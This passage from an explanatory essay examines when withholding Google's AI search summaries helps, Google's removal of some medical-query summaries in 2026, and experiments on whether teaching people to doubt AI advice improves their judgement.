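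Withholding answers does not change how well readers tell right answers from wrong ones, so the company has to pick out answers that are unusually likely to be wrong. In the example with 910 right answers and 90 wrong ones, suppose the company withheld 100. If it chose them at random, readers would accept about 73 fewer right answers and five fewer wrong ones. If 40 of the 100 were wrong, readers would accept 48 fewer right answers and 24 fewer wrong ones. Withholding at random makes sense only if accepting a wrong answer does more than about 13 times as much harm as accepting a right one does good. When 40 of the withheld answers are wrong, the harm has to be only more than twice the good.

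There is little sign that Google favors topics where cited pages support its AI summaries well. Across 19 categories, Xu and colleagues found no clear relationship between how often summaries appeared and how well the cited pages supported them (r = 0.31, p = 0.19). With so few categories, the study could have missed a moderate relationship. Google may also be selecting suitable searches within each category, which this comparison would not detect.

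The best-documented withdrawal came in January 2026, when Google removed AI Overviews from medical queries after a Guardian investigation. According to TechBriefly's *Google removes AI Overviews from medical queries* (2026), the summary for a search about the normal range for liver blood tests gave numbers without allowing for age, sex, ethnicity or nationality. IBTimes UK's *Google AI Health Overviews May Fail Patients When Medical Advice Matters Most* reports that health professionals warned that people with serious liver disease could think their results were normal and put off follow-up care.

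Google removed the summaries for some of the searches the newspaper had reported, including those about the normal range for liver tests. Similar searches, such as "LFT reference range", still produced summaries at first, but later checks found that they no longer did, according to Particle.news' *Google Removes AI Overviews for Select Health Searches After Safety Probe*. A spokesperson said Google does not comment on individual removals, TechSpot reports. The removals were evidently narrow, because Agnoli and colleagues still got summaries for 96.4% of their health questions in September 2026.

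These follow-up checks established whether a summary still appeared, not whether people ended up better informed. The browser experiment by Agarwal and Sen gives some idea of what people do without a summary. When the extension hid it, people made about as many searches as before but clicked on more outside links. Most of the extra clicks went to the top few results, especially the first.

Someone who looks up a liver test and sees no summary may therefore open the first link or just read the extract beneath it. Withholding the summary helps only if what they read instead is better, which it isn't if the extract gives the same range and leaves out the same context.

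### Teaching people to doubt

Telling people to be sceptical can make them worse at using advice. In two experiments by Peters and Scharlau, people classified images with help from an AI whose advice got worse over time. Urging them to distrust the AI did not improve their performance and tended to reduce it, according to TRR 318's *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI?*.

A short lesson in Estonia had a similar result. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, gave 36 students in their last year of school eight maths puzzles with ChatGPT's solutions, half of them wrong. Beforehand, 19 of the students spent about four minutes reading a text about how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it. The other 17 read only the text's general introduction.

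| | Introduction only | Full text |
|---|---|---|
| Right solutions accepted | 81% | 63% |
| Wrong solutions accepted | 56% | 49% |
| Sensitivity, d' | 0.73 | 0.37 |

Students' acceptance of right solutions fell significantly (p = 0.025). Their acceptance of wrong solutions fell less, and that fall could easily be due to chance. These figures suggest that the lesson made students more suspicious. It may also have made them less discerning, but 36 people are too few to be sure.

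The experiment may also have counted some careful students as under-reliant. Students who declined ChatGPT's solution had to choose from the other options, so anyone who wanted to work through the puzzle first and then reached the same answer could not give it.

Other lessons have done better. Puppart and Aru cite two experiments. In one, by Morrill and Noetel, a five-minute text reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance. In the other, by Chiang and Yin, people relied less on wrong advice after reading that an AI performs worse on unfamiliar kinds of data. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) found that lessons on AI improved how students managed their use of a language model in a science task. Chiang and Yin's readers learned when to be suspicious, which general advice to be careful doesn't teach. The markers in the election experiment helped in a similar way, by showing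 people which results to read.

Readers of AI summaries rarely learn that they were wrong, so practice with feedback might teach them which answers to doubt. The evidence for this is modest so far. Wrong advice still misled people when Shaw and Nave gave them feedback after each puzzle. Feedback on a bat-and-ball puzzle may also do little to help someone reading about liver tests, where the mistakes look different.
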